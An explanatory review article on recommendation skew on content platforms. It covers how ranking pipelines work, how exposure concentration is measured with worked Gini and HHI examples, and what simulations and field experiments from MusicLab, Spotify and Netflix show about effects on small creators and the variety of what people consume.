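# Recommendation skew on content platforms: effects on small creators' earnings, variety and long-run welfare

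## What is recommendation skew, and how is it measured?

Video, music and social platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, so they rely on recommender systems. This software chooses and orders the items each user sees by predicting what that user will watch, play or like. It distributes exposure, which is the number of times a platform shows a creator's items to users, whether or not anyone watches. Recommendation skew is the concentration of that exposure on a few items or creators.

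People who worry about skew often make several claims at once. For example, *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026), a modelling paper, links three in one sentence of its introduction: algorithms favour a few stars, the ecosystem is skewed, and the vast majority of creators struggle to earn a living wage. Counting views is enough to show that attention is unequal. Whether ranking causes the inequality depends on what would have happened under a different ranking, and whether the inequality does harm depends on how well off creators and audiences would otherwise have been.

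### How a feed is made

Instagram's Explore page, where users find posts from people they do not follow, is one of the better documented cases. Meta (2023) explained in an engineering post that the pool holds billions of items and that scoring all of them for every visitor would take too long, so it narrows the pool in stages. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* page, updated in June 2026, a retrieval stage first picks up to 1,500 candidates for the user, some from authors the user has engaged with and some that resemble posts the user has engaged with. A light model cuts these to 100, and a heavier model ranks them.

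The light model is a "two-tower" network. One tower represents the user as a list of numbers, the other does the same for each item, and the closeness of the two lists gives a rough prediction of interest. Meta can compute the item lists in advance, so the model takes little computation to run. However, it cannot use the history between a particular user and a particular item, which is usually the most informative data. Only the heavier model can use that history, and it scores only the posts that passed the earlier stages.

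For each surviving post the heavier model predicts several actions, and Meta combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

score = Σ wₐ pₐ

Here pₐ is the predicted probability that the user takes action a, and wₐ is the weight that the company's engineers give that action. Clicks and likes have positive weights, and a request to see less of something has a negative one. Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, even if the posts and the audience stay the same. For example, if a click has a weight of 1, a like 5 and a "see less" request −10, then post A, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.01, scores 0.40. Post B, with probabilities of 0.22, 0.06 and 0.01, scores 0.42 and ranks first. If the weight on likes is lowered to 2, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.24, so A ranks first.

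A last step applies rules to adjust the order. Meta may avoid showing posts by the same author in a row. TikTok replaces videos that are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, and excludes anything by an account holder under 16. The funnel is no longer the only possible design. *TGR* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a single generative model meant to replace retrieval, ranking and re-ranking, though it still produces a short ordered list.

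An item's place in a recommendation list affects how many people watch it, apart from its appeal, because viewers don't give every position equal attention. A click on the top video is therefore partly a result of its position. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a paper on YouTube Music, describes how YouTube's "watch next" ranker corrects for this. During training, a small side network learns a correction from each item's position and the user's device, and the engineers drop that correction when the system serves real users.

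*The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) describes professional creators' income as depending largely on views and followers, which depend on the recommender system. A viewer who stops after thirty videos might have liked the fortieth almost as much as the first, but the fortieth video's creator gets nothing from that visit.

### Unequal attention, popularity bias and the superstar effect

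Unequal attention means that some creators get many more views than others. Popularity bias is the stronger claim that a system recommends popular items more often than users' preferences would justify. A feed can distribute attention extremely unequally without popularity bias if most people prefer the same few things.

In 1981, long before feeds existed, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why top performers earn so much more than those just below them when most of the audience can barely hear the difference. According to an article by the Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, his explanation has two conditions. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, and technology lets one performer serve a very large audience at little extra cost.

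Suppose every listener finds one singer five percent better than another. If they perform only in concert halls, the better singer fills her hall and the other sings to people who could not get a seat. With recordings, the better singer can serve everyone, and her rival keeps an audience only by charging less. The five percent difference in appeal becomes a very large difference in income, even without an algorithm. On a platform funded by advertising, the rival cannot cut her price because viewers already pay nothing.

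Tastes differ, though, and Anderson drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology in *The Long Tail*, an influential 2004 *Wired* article that became a book in 2006. He argued that hits dominated because shelves, screens and airtime were scarce. A record shop had to sell about two copies of a CD a year to justify stocking it. An online shop has no such minimum, so the many items with very small audiences, the long tail, could together form a bigger market than the hits. Anderson reported that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, roughly the number a large bookshop carried. Recommendations contributed to this. Amazon's software suggested a forgotten mountaineering book, *Touching the Void*, to readers of a new bestseller on the same subject, and the old book went on to outsell the new one by more than two to one.

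The evidence for the long tail is compatible with a great deal of concentration. On Rhapsody, an early streaming service with more than 735,000 tracks, listeners played every one of the top 400,000 at least once a month. That figure shows how many tracks found an audience, but not how large the audiences were. Anderson also noted that tracks outside the top 10,000 drew more plays than the top 10,000 did. But those 10,000 tracks were only about 1.4 percent of the catalogue, and they could still have taken nearly half of all listening. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School tested the thesis in 2008 on more than 32 million Rhapsody plays and found that the top tenth of titles took most of the listening, according to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale*. Anderson and Elberse were describing the same service, and they disagree partly about which measure to use.

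### Four ways to put a number on skew

Suppose ten creators share 1,000 views. One gets 910 and the other nine get 10 each.

The simplest measure is a top share, usually that of the top 1 percent. The example has only ten creators, so the nearest equivalent is the leading creator's share, which is 91 percent. Coverage is the proportion of creators, or of items, that the system shows at least once. Every creator in the example got some views, so coverage is 100 percent, which shows that coverage alone can miss a large skew.

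The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. The leader contributes 0.91², or 0.8281, and each of the others 0.01², or 0.0001, for a total of about 0.83. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized creators who would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.2 in this case.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole group. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, use the following form, where the n creators stand in order from least to most exposed and rᵢ is the exposure of the creator in place i:

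G = Σ (2i − n − 1) rᵢ / (n Σ rᵢ)

With ten creators, the weights in brackets run −9, −7, −5 and so on up to +9. The nine small creators contribute −90 in total and the leader contributes 9 × 910, or 8,190. Dividing the sum, 8,100, by 10 × 1,000 gives 0.81. The highest possible value for ten creators is 0.9, reached when one of them gets everything, and this maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.

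| How ten creators share 1,000 views | Leader's share | Coverage | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 200 each for five, none for the rest | 20% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 910 for one, 10 for each of the rest | 91% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 for one, none for the rest | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The measures can give very different results. If 100 of 1,000 creators share all the views equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.9, the same as in the table's last row, but the HHI is only 0.01, which by that measure's standard is a competitive market. The HHI is more useful to someone worried about a few stars having power over a platform, while the Gini coefficient or coverage better reflects the situation of the 900 creators with no audience.

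The result also depends on which creators the analyst counts. In the table's last row, excluding the nine creators with no views would leave one creator and a Gini coefficient of 0. Morini and colleagues include items that were never shown, which they can do because they run a simulated platform. Outside researchers who collect what users see usually have no record of the items that were available but never shown.

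Measured skew also depends on the period covered. If a different one of the ten creators gets the 910 views each day, the Gini coefficient is 0.81 every day but 0 over ten days, since everyone ends up with 1,000 views. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compared two Chinese video platforms, Kuaishou, which specialises in short videos, and Bilibili. It found that the same creator's videos varied more in popularity on Kuaishou, where ordinary creators were also more likely to have a hit, while on Bilibili popular creators stayed popular. Two such platforms could look equally skewed on a single day, even though they are quite different for a creator trying to get started.

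### Variety for one viewer and variety for all

Individual diversity is the range of items that one person consumes, and aggregate diversity is the range that all users consume as a group. The two do not necessarily move together.

In a simple example, four viewers each watch three videos an evening, all from one creator, and each viewer follows a different creator. The platform then introduces recommendations, and all four viewers start watching one video each from creators 1, 2 and 3. Each viewer now watches three creators instead of one, but the group as a whole watches three instead of four, and creator 4 has lost their entire audience. The HHI of views has risen from 0.25 to 0.33.

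A platform may accurately report that its users have broadened their tastes even as small creators lose ground. Recommendations can also narrow each person's tastes while increasing variety across the platform, if they steer people into different niches.

### Compared with what?

A Gini coefficient of 0.81 means that exposure is concentrated. Whether that concentration is bias depends on what exposure would otherwise have been, and different baselines give different answers.

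The usual baseline is newest-first order, which involves no prediction but distributed exposure very unequally in a simulation by Morini and colleagues. They ran 1,000 artificial users for 30 simulated days, with feeds of 12 posts from the previous 36 hours. All users behaved alike and picked posts from their feeds at random, so no post deserved more attention than any other. Newest-first order still produced a Gini coefficient of 0.68 across posts, and only 38.5 percent of posts ever appeared in a feed, because new posts kept pushing older ones out of a limited number of slots. Compared with this baseline, ranking by popularity concentrated exposure, raising the coefficient to 0.99 and cutting coverage to 1.8 percent. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories have liked, spread exposure more evenly, with a coefficient of 0.20 and 99.4 percent coverage. The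 0.20 may not carry over to real platforms, because the simulated users reacted at random and so had no shared tastes for the filter to find.

Newest-first order gave a coefficient of about 0.32 across creators, less than half the figure for posts, because luck evens out for people who post many times. In real social networks, some accounts also start with far more followers. When the simulated feed favoured followed accounts and ranked them by popularity, the best-connected 5% of creators reached about 40 percentage points more of the users than under newest-first order within the same follower network. Ranking and network jointly produced that advantage, so Morini and colleagues warn against attributing inequality on a live platform to the recommender alone.

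A feed in random order treats every item alike, but it still departs from viewers' tastes because people do not choose at random. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used each user's own history as the baseline and tested whether algorithms recommended more items with content warnings, such as one for gore, than the user normally chose. A list of the most popular titles exceeded this baseline the most with film data, while random order exceeded it the most with fan fiction. Personalised ranking exceeded it the least in both. The study concerns sensitive content, not small creators, but the same method can be applied to them.

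Users' tastes are the baseline closest to what "popularity bias" means, but they are the hardest to observe. In the earlier example, one of ten creators received 910 of 1,000 views, about nine times the 100 or so that random order would have given. If viewers who could compare all ten would have picked this creator 400 times, the feed has more than doubled the creator's natural audience, which is popularity bias. If they would have picked this creator 910 times, the skew is a superstar effect and the system has predicted tastes well. However, platforms mostly infer tastes from past viewing, which reflects earlier recommendations. This feedback loop can make a biased feed appear to match users' tastes.

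### Who counts as small

Labels for creators vary, as the measures do. Researchers often divide creators into superstars, a middle tail of moderately popular creators, and the long tail, with no agreed boundaries between them. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, worked with a leading short-video platform in Asia and defined small creators as those who had never reached 1,000 followers, which included about 99 percent of the platform's creators. Under this definition, the superstars and the middle tail together make up the remaining 1 percent or so.

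Others use relative cut-offs. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, report results for "emerging" creators on YouTube, identified by recent global percentiles instead of follower count. The number of small creators falls when some of them grow past a follower threshold, but a percentile cut-off keeps that number the same even if every creator's audience grows, because one creator can leave the group only if another enters it.

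## Why do ranking systems favour what is already popular?

Popular items tend to score well under a formula like Instagram's, which adds up predicted clicks and likes, even if the formula has no term that rewards popularity. People like many of these items, but the platform also has more data on them, and the views an item got yesterday affect who sees it today.

### Too little data on a newcomer

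Cold start is the difficulty of recommending an item or creator about which the system has little or no data. Suppose a platform ranks videos by the share of views that lead to a like, which averages 5 percent. A new video has 2 likes from 10 views, a raw rate of 20 percent. An older one has 10 likes from 100 views, or 10 percent. The raw rate would put the new video first, but two likes from ten views is weak evidence. Out of 1,000 ordinary videos with a true rate of 5 percent, about 86 would get at least two likes from their first ten views by luck, and a large platform that ranked by raw rate would fill its feeds with them.

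A standard remedy is to pull each rate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the average is worth 100 views, every video starts with 100 imaginary views and 5 imaginary likes:

adjusted rate = (likes + 5) / (views + 100)

The new video now scores 7/110, or 6.4 percent, and the older one scores 15/200, or 7.5 percent, so the older one ranks first.

The new video's score of 6.4 percent is a sensible prediction from 10 views, but it may be too low. Suppose the video appeals to 20 percent of viewers. Another 15 views would bring about three more likes. With 5 likes from 25 views, it would score 8 percent and overtake the older video. But if the feed has room for only one of the two and shows the older video, the new one gets no more views and its score stays at 6.4 percent.

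The alternative is exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. At the adjusted rates, the platform would lose only about a sixth of a like by showing the new video fifteen times in place of the older one. A system that always picks the highest current score never makes such a swap, because the score leaves out the value of learning.

Shrinkage can favour the item with fewer views. A video with no views scores 5 percent, which puts it ahead of one with 2 likes from 100 views, at 3.5 percent. A new video therefore ranks above videos that have proved worse than average and below those that have proved better. But a platform that fills a few dozen slots from a catalogue of billions will usually have enough proven videos to do so without any new ones.

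Real ranking systems can also compare a new video with similar older ones, which helps before it has any views but can't show what is unusual about it. Systems lack data on new users too, and one way to handle this is to show them what most people watch, a default that Netflix has modelled.

### How attention compounds

Differences between creators grow when views lead to more views. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, describe this with a simple "mixed copying" model. At each step, one new creator joins and one unit of attention, such as a follow, goes to a creator. With probability γ (gamma), that creator is picked at random. With probability 1 − γ, the choice is weighted by how many follows each creator already has. The higher γ is, the more the platform explores instead of promoting creators who are already popular.

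After t steps there are t creators, who have about t follows between them. Consider one who has x follows. The random part gives this creator an expected γ/t of the next follow, since everybody's chance is equal. The proportional part gives (1 − γ)x/t. Together:

growth in x per step = (γ + (1 − γ)x) / t

A creator who joined at step j starts with no follows. Solving the equation from that starting point gives the creator's total at step t:

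x = γ/(1 − γ) × [(t/j)^(1 − γ) − 1]

Everything now depends on how early the creator joined. To find how many creators have more than k follows, one asks how small j must be for x to exceed k. For large k, the share of creators who joined that early falls in proportion to k^(−1/(1 − γ)). That is the share above k. The share at any particular value of k falls one power faster, as k^(−α), where

α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

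This α (alpha) is the power-law exponent, which describes how quickly very large values become rare. A lower α means more concentration at the top.

With γ = 0.5, half of all attention is random and α = 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. As γ approaches 0, α approaches 2, but the model can't reach this limit because if all attention followed existing attention, a newcomer with no follows would never receive a first one. The same equations give the share of all follows that goes to the top 1 percent of creators.

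| Share of attention given at random (γ) | α | Creators with ten times the attention are rarer by a factor of | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 13 | 70% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 2 | 10 | approaching 100% |

All creators in the model are equally good, and the top 1 percent are those who joined first. With γ = 0.5, a creator who joined when the platform had 1 percent of its current creators has about 22 times as many follows as one who joined when it had 50 percent. With γ = 0.1, the ratio is about 72.

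The model has no recommender in it either. Word of mouth could distribute attention in the same way, so a power law in real data doesn't show that a ranking system caused it. The exponent doesn't identify γ. The best-known model of this kind, which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, has no random part and still gives α = 3, because each newcomer arrives with some links of its own. Strauss and colleagues estimate exponents of around 2 for creators' earnings and attribute them to compounding, but differences in talent, amplified by Rosen's superstar effect, could also produce a heavy tail.

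### What popularity ranking does to identical posts

Morini and colleagues replaced γ with actual ranking rules in a simulation where a post could get ahead only by luck. Popularity ranking gave the most extreme result, with a Gini coefficient of 0.99 and only 1.8 percent of posts shown.

Early reactions largely determined how much exposure a post got later in the simulation. The rank correlation between posts' reactions in their first two hours and their exposure after that was 0.98, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Posts could attract reactions only while they were in somebody's feed, and the feed showed posts that already had reactions. Only 29.2 percent of creators had any post shown, against 99.6 percent under newest-first order, although longer simulated periods reduced the number with no exposure.

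The effect was weaker when popularity ranking filled most of the feed with posts from accounts the user followed. The correlation then peaked at about 0.77, and 74.3 percent of posts appeared at least once. Posts could succeed separately within several small networks of followed accounts. This protection weakened when Morini and colleagues raised the number of users from 1,000 to 10,000 and each user's network grew with it. At the largest size, the follower-based feed behaved much like the global one.

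Collaborative filtering spread exposure far more evenly because of how it built its lists. For each user, it found the 50 others whose likes overlapped most with that user's, then ranked posts by how many of those 50 had liked them. Every user had a different set of 50 and so got a different list, and early reactions had almost no effect on later exposure.

On a real platform, the outcome could be the reverse. Morini and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same kind of filtering amplifies popularity bias when it learns from real records, in which a few items already have most of the likes. The system treats two people who both like a current hit as similar, then recommends to each the hits the other likes. The simulation used random likes and short-lived posts, so it had no lasting hits.

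A simulation can hold tastes, quality and behaviour fixed while the ranking rule changes, so it is good evidence that popularity ranking is enough to create extreme skew among equals. It can't show how much of the skew on YouTube or TikTok comes from ranking. Morini and colleagues left out the relevance of content, the extra attention the top position gets and creators' efforts to adapt to the algorithm. Large platforms also don't rank by popularity alone. When the simulation combined recency, followed accounts, topics and signals from similar users in one score, the Gini coefficient was 0.46 and 97.6 percent of posts appeared. This was more even than showing posts from followed accounts newest first.

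### The same songs in eight worlds

A song's popularity depends partly on its quality and on listeners' tastes. To find out how much depends on luck, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same music market several times. Their website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them teenagers and young adults in the United States. Visitors could play, rate and download the songs.

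In each of two experiments, about 1,400 visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured how appealing each song was to people who didn't know what others had chosen. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so a song's popularity could differ between them only because of chance and its later effects.

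The first experiment in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) showed songs in a grid in random order. The second used a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is a simple form of popularity ranking. The Gini coefficient of downloads ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds with random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 with sorting, so every sorted world was more unequal than every unsorted one. Among visitors to the second experiment who saw no download counts, the coefficient was only 0.19.

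Sorting the songs raised the chance that a visitor played the most popular one from about 20 percent, under random order, to almost 50 percent. The chance of playing an average song fell from 7 percent to about 5 percent.

The most popular song differed between worlds. One song came first out of 48 in one world and fortieth in another, according to a passage by Watts quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*. Sorting also raised the average difference between worlds by about half, though this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the songs with the most appeal rarely did badly and those with the least rarely did well, while the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

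MusicLab was a small market, and its median visitor played one song and downloaded none (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Supporting Online Material*). The comparison between the two layouts is also flawed, because the researchers recruited from different parts of a teen website and the share of women rose from 36 to 74 percent. A third experiment helps address this. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted layout with 2,930 older and more international visitors and found about as much inequality as in the second experiment. However, these visitors played roughly twice as many songs each, and the worlds diverged less. Salganik and Watts suspect that the additional listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, which is the purpose of exploration.

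In the sorted layout, a popular song had both a high download count and a high position, so the original experiment couldn't separate their effects. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later attempts to do so. Hogg and Lerman found that position mattered twice as much as the social signal, and another replication found that the signal had no effect. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the MusicLab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and concluded that other people's choices affected which songs visitors sampled but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

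These corrections weaken the case that people imitate each other but strengthen the case that ranking matters. A feed directly controls the position of each item, and on an app that plays the next video automatically, it also controls most of what people sample.

Early luck matters outside the laboratory too. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a trial of more than 100,000 website comments, in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some comments an artificial vote when they first appeared. Comments given a positive vote were more likely to attract further positive votes. A negative vote had no lasting effect on the total because other users made up for it, so good early luck may compound more readily than bad.

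### Data that the feed never collects

In the MusicLab experiment, every song was on the page, even the least popular one. A feed can leave a video out altogether, and then the platform learns nothing about whether people would have watched it.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where an average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. The platform wanted to reduce late-night use, so 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform added a small constant to the ranking score of these clips for a randomly chosen tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, the boost stopped for that user. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users eligible for the boost with 100,000 who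 were not.

The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the boosted group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. These figures are averages over the whole boosted group, although only about 18 percent of it saw a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

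The platform's recommendations also changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos' share of recommendations was 3.9 percent larger in the boosted group than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 percent smaller. These shifts are small, since games made up only about 4 percent of the feed to begin with. Categories gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the experiment.

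Luo and colleagues attribute this to missing data. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and got few reactions from them. The researchers call such feedback self-censoring. Updating a system also takes resources, so weak signals can leave it in what they call an inaction zone, where its estimate is wrong but it gets too little evidence to change it. The boost produced reactions that ordinary ranking would never have collected, and the system adjusted to them.

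Luo and colleagues inferred this learning from the recommendations and did not observe it inside the model. Users became more willing to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, not just celebrity-related ones, which is evidence against the clips having worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking does not control, didn't change, and this counts against a general increase in attachment to the app. The estimates also suggest that recommendations changed most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as Luo and colleagues expected, but this support is weaker because the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

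The measured effects are probably too small because of interference, which occurs when treating one group in an experiment also changes outcomes for the comparison group. Here the same system learned from both groups, so some of what it learned from the boosted users may also have changed the control group's feeds.

Small creators did not benefit from this campaign. The celebrities had between about 100,000 and more than 10 million followers, so the experiment shows only that a large platform can miss demand that one extra video reveals. Platforms have less data on small creators, who are more exposed to the same problem, but the experiment did not test whether there is hidden demand for their videos.

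### Popularity as evidence of quality

A ranker that ignored popularity would serve its users badly. In the shrinkage example, the available evidence justified the older video's lead, since ten likes from a hundred views are harder to get by luck than two from ten. In MusicLab, a song's average success across the eight worlds was strongly related to its appeal among visitors who saw no download counts.

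In *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts also tested a false popularity signal by inverting the songs' true popularity in a version of the market used by 12,207 people. For most songs, the false ranking became true over time because people chose songs that appeared popular. But the best songs recovered in the long run, according to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*. The inversion also made popularity a poorer guide to appeal and reduced total downloads.

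Popularity is informative, but a raw count of likes reflects both how much people liked something and how often the platform showed it. Suppose one video has 200 likes from 4,000 views and another has 30 likes from 300. The first has more likes, but the second has twice the like rate and a higher adjusted score, 8.8 percent against 5.0. Dividing by views corrects for most of the difference in exposure, but it doesn't correct for position or help a video that has had no views.

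*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses a mathematical model of a market like MusicLab. In the model, if the site orders songs by quality instead of popularity, showing people the download counts always makes the market more efficient, and the outcome no longer depends on luck. The paper concludes that social influence makes outcomes unpredictable only when the site uses it badly. To follow this advice, a platform would have to know each song's quality, which it can learn by letting people hear songs that have no download history yet.

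Ranking songs by quality also leads to an unequal market. In the model, the market converges on blockbusters because the best songs get the best positions, and their download counts then attract still more listeners.

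## Do better recommenders concentrate attention or spread it?

If a ranking system favours hits because it has too little data on everything else, a system that learns more from the same data should recommend a wider range of items. But a more accurate system may also have more influence over what people choose, and if its errors favour popular items, it could send more people to the same few items. Researchers have reported both outcomes. Much of the disagreement comes from their use of different baselines, including no recommender, a list of popular items and an older version of the same software.

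### A shop that recommends what sells

The best-known argument that recommenders concentrate sales comes from Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a group of similar customers who each buy one product in turn. Without advice, a customer buys white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more within the group, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

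p(1 − r) if white is behind, and p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead.

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. Without a recommender, white gets 70 percent of sales. With one, white gets 85 percent of sales while it leads and 35 percent while it trails. Eventually one product takes a permanent lead, and white's share settles at one of these two levels. White wins in about 73 percent of markets. In the other 27 percent, black ends up with 65 percent of sales, although most customers would have picked white without advice. The average outcome is more concentrated than 70–30, and Fleder and Hosanagar find the same for most other values of p and r.

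This result requires a recommender that uses only sales data and always recommends the product that has sold more. Customers must also follow a poor suggestion as readily as a good one, since r is the same for both products.

Fleder and Hosanagar relaxed these assumptions in a simulation with 50 consumers and 50 products, placed on a map so that each consumer prefers nearby products. Consumers start out knowing many mainstream products in the middle of the map and a few close to their own tastes. A recommendation makes a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. After 200 rounds of purchases without recommendations, the simulation switched on a collaborative filter that suggests the product similar customers have bought most. The Gini coefficient of sales rose from 0.72 to 0.81 on average. A second filter divided each product's sales among similar customers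 by its total sales, to avoid repeatedly suggesting obvious hits. With this filter, the coefficient still rose to 0.74 on average, although it fell in 17 percent of the simulated markets.

Consumers who used the second filter bought an average of 1.83 different products each, up from 1.67. They were finding products that were new to them but that many others had already bought.

When recommendations only informed consumers and did not make a product more tempting, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4 percent, and the second filter lowered it by the same amount. A list of the five best-selling products produced a coefficient of 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either filter would make its sales less concentrated, even though both filters concentrate sales compared with having no recommendations.

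### Concentration without a feedback loop

In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, concentration builds up because each sale influences the next recommendation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial intelligence recommendations* that a recommender can concentrate demand even without this feedback loop. In their simulated market, consumers don't know the available products. Without a recommender, they inspect products in random order, each inspection takes a little effort, and they stop when they find one that is good enough. With a recommender, each consumer first sees the product the system predicts they will like best, then either takes it or starts searching.

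The system uses matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and each item with a few numbers and combines them to predict a rating. It estimates these numbers from users' past ratings, which in the simulation cover only about 1.2 percent of possible user-item pairs. The researchers gave the system the correct form of users' preferences, so any mistakes come from the shortage of data.

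Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, report that the recommender doubled the HHI when products differed only in whom they suited, raised it by 153 percent when they differed only in quality, and raised it by 215 percent when they differed in both. Products at the edges of the market lost between 16 and 38 percent of their share. To test for a feedback loop, they compared a system trained on ratings of randomly chosen items with one trained on ratings of items it had recommended itself. The loop made little difference, so they attribute the concentration mainly to the algorithm's estimates.

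Consumers were 1.2 to 5.8 percent better off with the recommender, because they found better matches and searched less. When the researchers let sellers set prices, average prices rose by 7 to 15 percent, which offset most of this gain. A free video feed has no direct equivalent of this price effect.

Random search probably explains part of the concentration. People who inspect products in random order and stop early will scatter their purchases, so almost any system that directs them would seem to concentrate purchases by comparison. But that can't be the whole explanation. *Supplier competition on subscription-based platforms in the presence of recommender systems* (Castellini, Fletcher and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that biases in recommender systems make markets more concentrated, and its baseline, according to Calvano and colleagues, was fully informed consumers.

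### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Field experiments have the advantage that real people choose among real items. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports one on about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries. Four of the six authors worked at Spotify. One group received podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to, while the other received podcasts popular among people in the same demographic group. The recommendations were designed only to increase podcast listening.

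Holtz and colleagues report that personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent. It also reduced the average diversity of each person's listening by about 11.5 percent, while diversity across all users rose by about 6 percent. Personalised lists can steer a comedy fan and a history fan into different niches, while a list of popular shows gives both the same mix.

Ashton Anderson, Lucas Maystre and colleagues found a similar narrowing for music in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020). They measured how similar each user's songs were to one another. Listening that came from recommendations was less diverse than listening that users chose themselves, and people whose listening became more diverse over time also relied less on recommendations. These are correlations, so they don't show that recommendations caused the narrowing. The researchers also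 ran a randomised experiment, in which recommendations worked better for people with narrower tastes. A platform that looks only at immediate results may therefore have the most success with the listeners who explore least.

The podcast experiment is good evidence that personalisation spreads attention more widely than a popularity list does. It doesn't show what happens when an already personalised system improves, which is the more relevant comparison for large platforms today.

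### The Netflix experiment

Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure the combined effect of its updates. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used one of these tests, which ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and included 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start of the test. The treatment group, like most subscribers, got each update as Netflix released it.

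The updates were routine. Engineers changed the ranking model's architecture and training, adjusted how much weight different user actions had in training, added specialised rankers for parts of the interface, and updated the models' training data. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by how often both groups played them. They called the top 5 percent superstars, the next 45 percent the middle tail, and the bottom 50 percent the long tail, then calculated each category's share of every subscriber's recommendations and plays. The updates moved both recommendations and plays away from superstars, especially the very top percentile, and most of the lost share went to the middle tail. The long tail's share barely changed. The pattern was the same when the researchers ranked titles by the control group's plays alone, so it didn't come from the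 treatment changing which titles fell into each category.

Concentration, measured by the HHI, fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. The smaller drop for plays makes sense because subscribers can still search for a hit or continue a series they have already started.

Subscribers with the updated system also watched slightly more. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent, plays by 0.62 percent, and days with at least one play by 0.21 percent. The share of plays that came from recommendations, counting only the first play of each session, rose by 0.5 percent. These effects are small, but they came from about two months of ordinary engineering work, and the weekly engagement gains held steady or grew throughout the test.

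The evidence on whether people liked what they watched is less clear. They watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings. But the proportion of plays that lasted that long fell slightly, as did the proportion of positive ratings. Aridor and colleagues suspect that better recommendations led people to start extra titles that suited them a little less. They tried to correct for this but couldn't establish whether the titles that replaced earlier choices were better or worse.

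The number of different titles each subscriber played rose by 1.2 percent, about twice the increase in total plays. On Netflix, variety increased both for individuals and for the audience as a whole, unlike on Spotify. Together, the simulations and the two field experiments cover all four combinations of rising or falling variety for individuals and for the whole audience.

| Comparison | One person's range | Everyone's range |
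|---|---|---|
| Basic filter instead of no recommender (Fleder and Hosanagar, simulation) | Narrower: 1.67 to 1.47 products each | Narrower: Gini 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Filter that discounts hits instead of no recommender (same simulation) | Wider: 1.67 to 1.83 products each | Narrower: Gini 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Personalised podcasts instead of popular ones (Holtz and colleagues) | Narrower: diversity down 11.5% | Wider: diversity up 6% |
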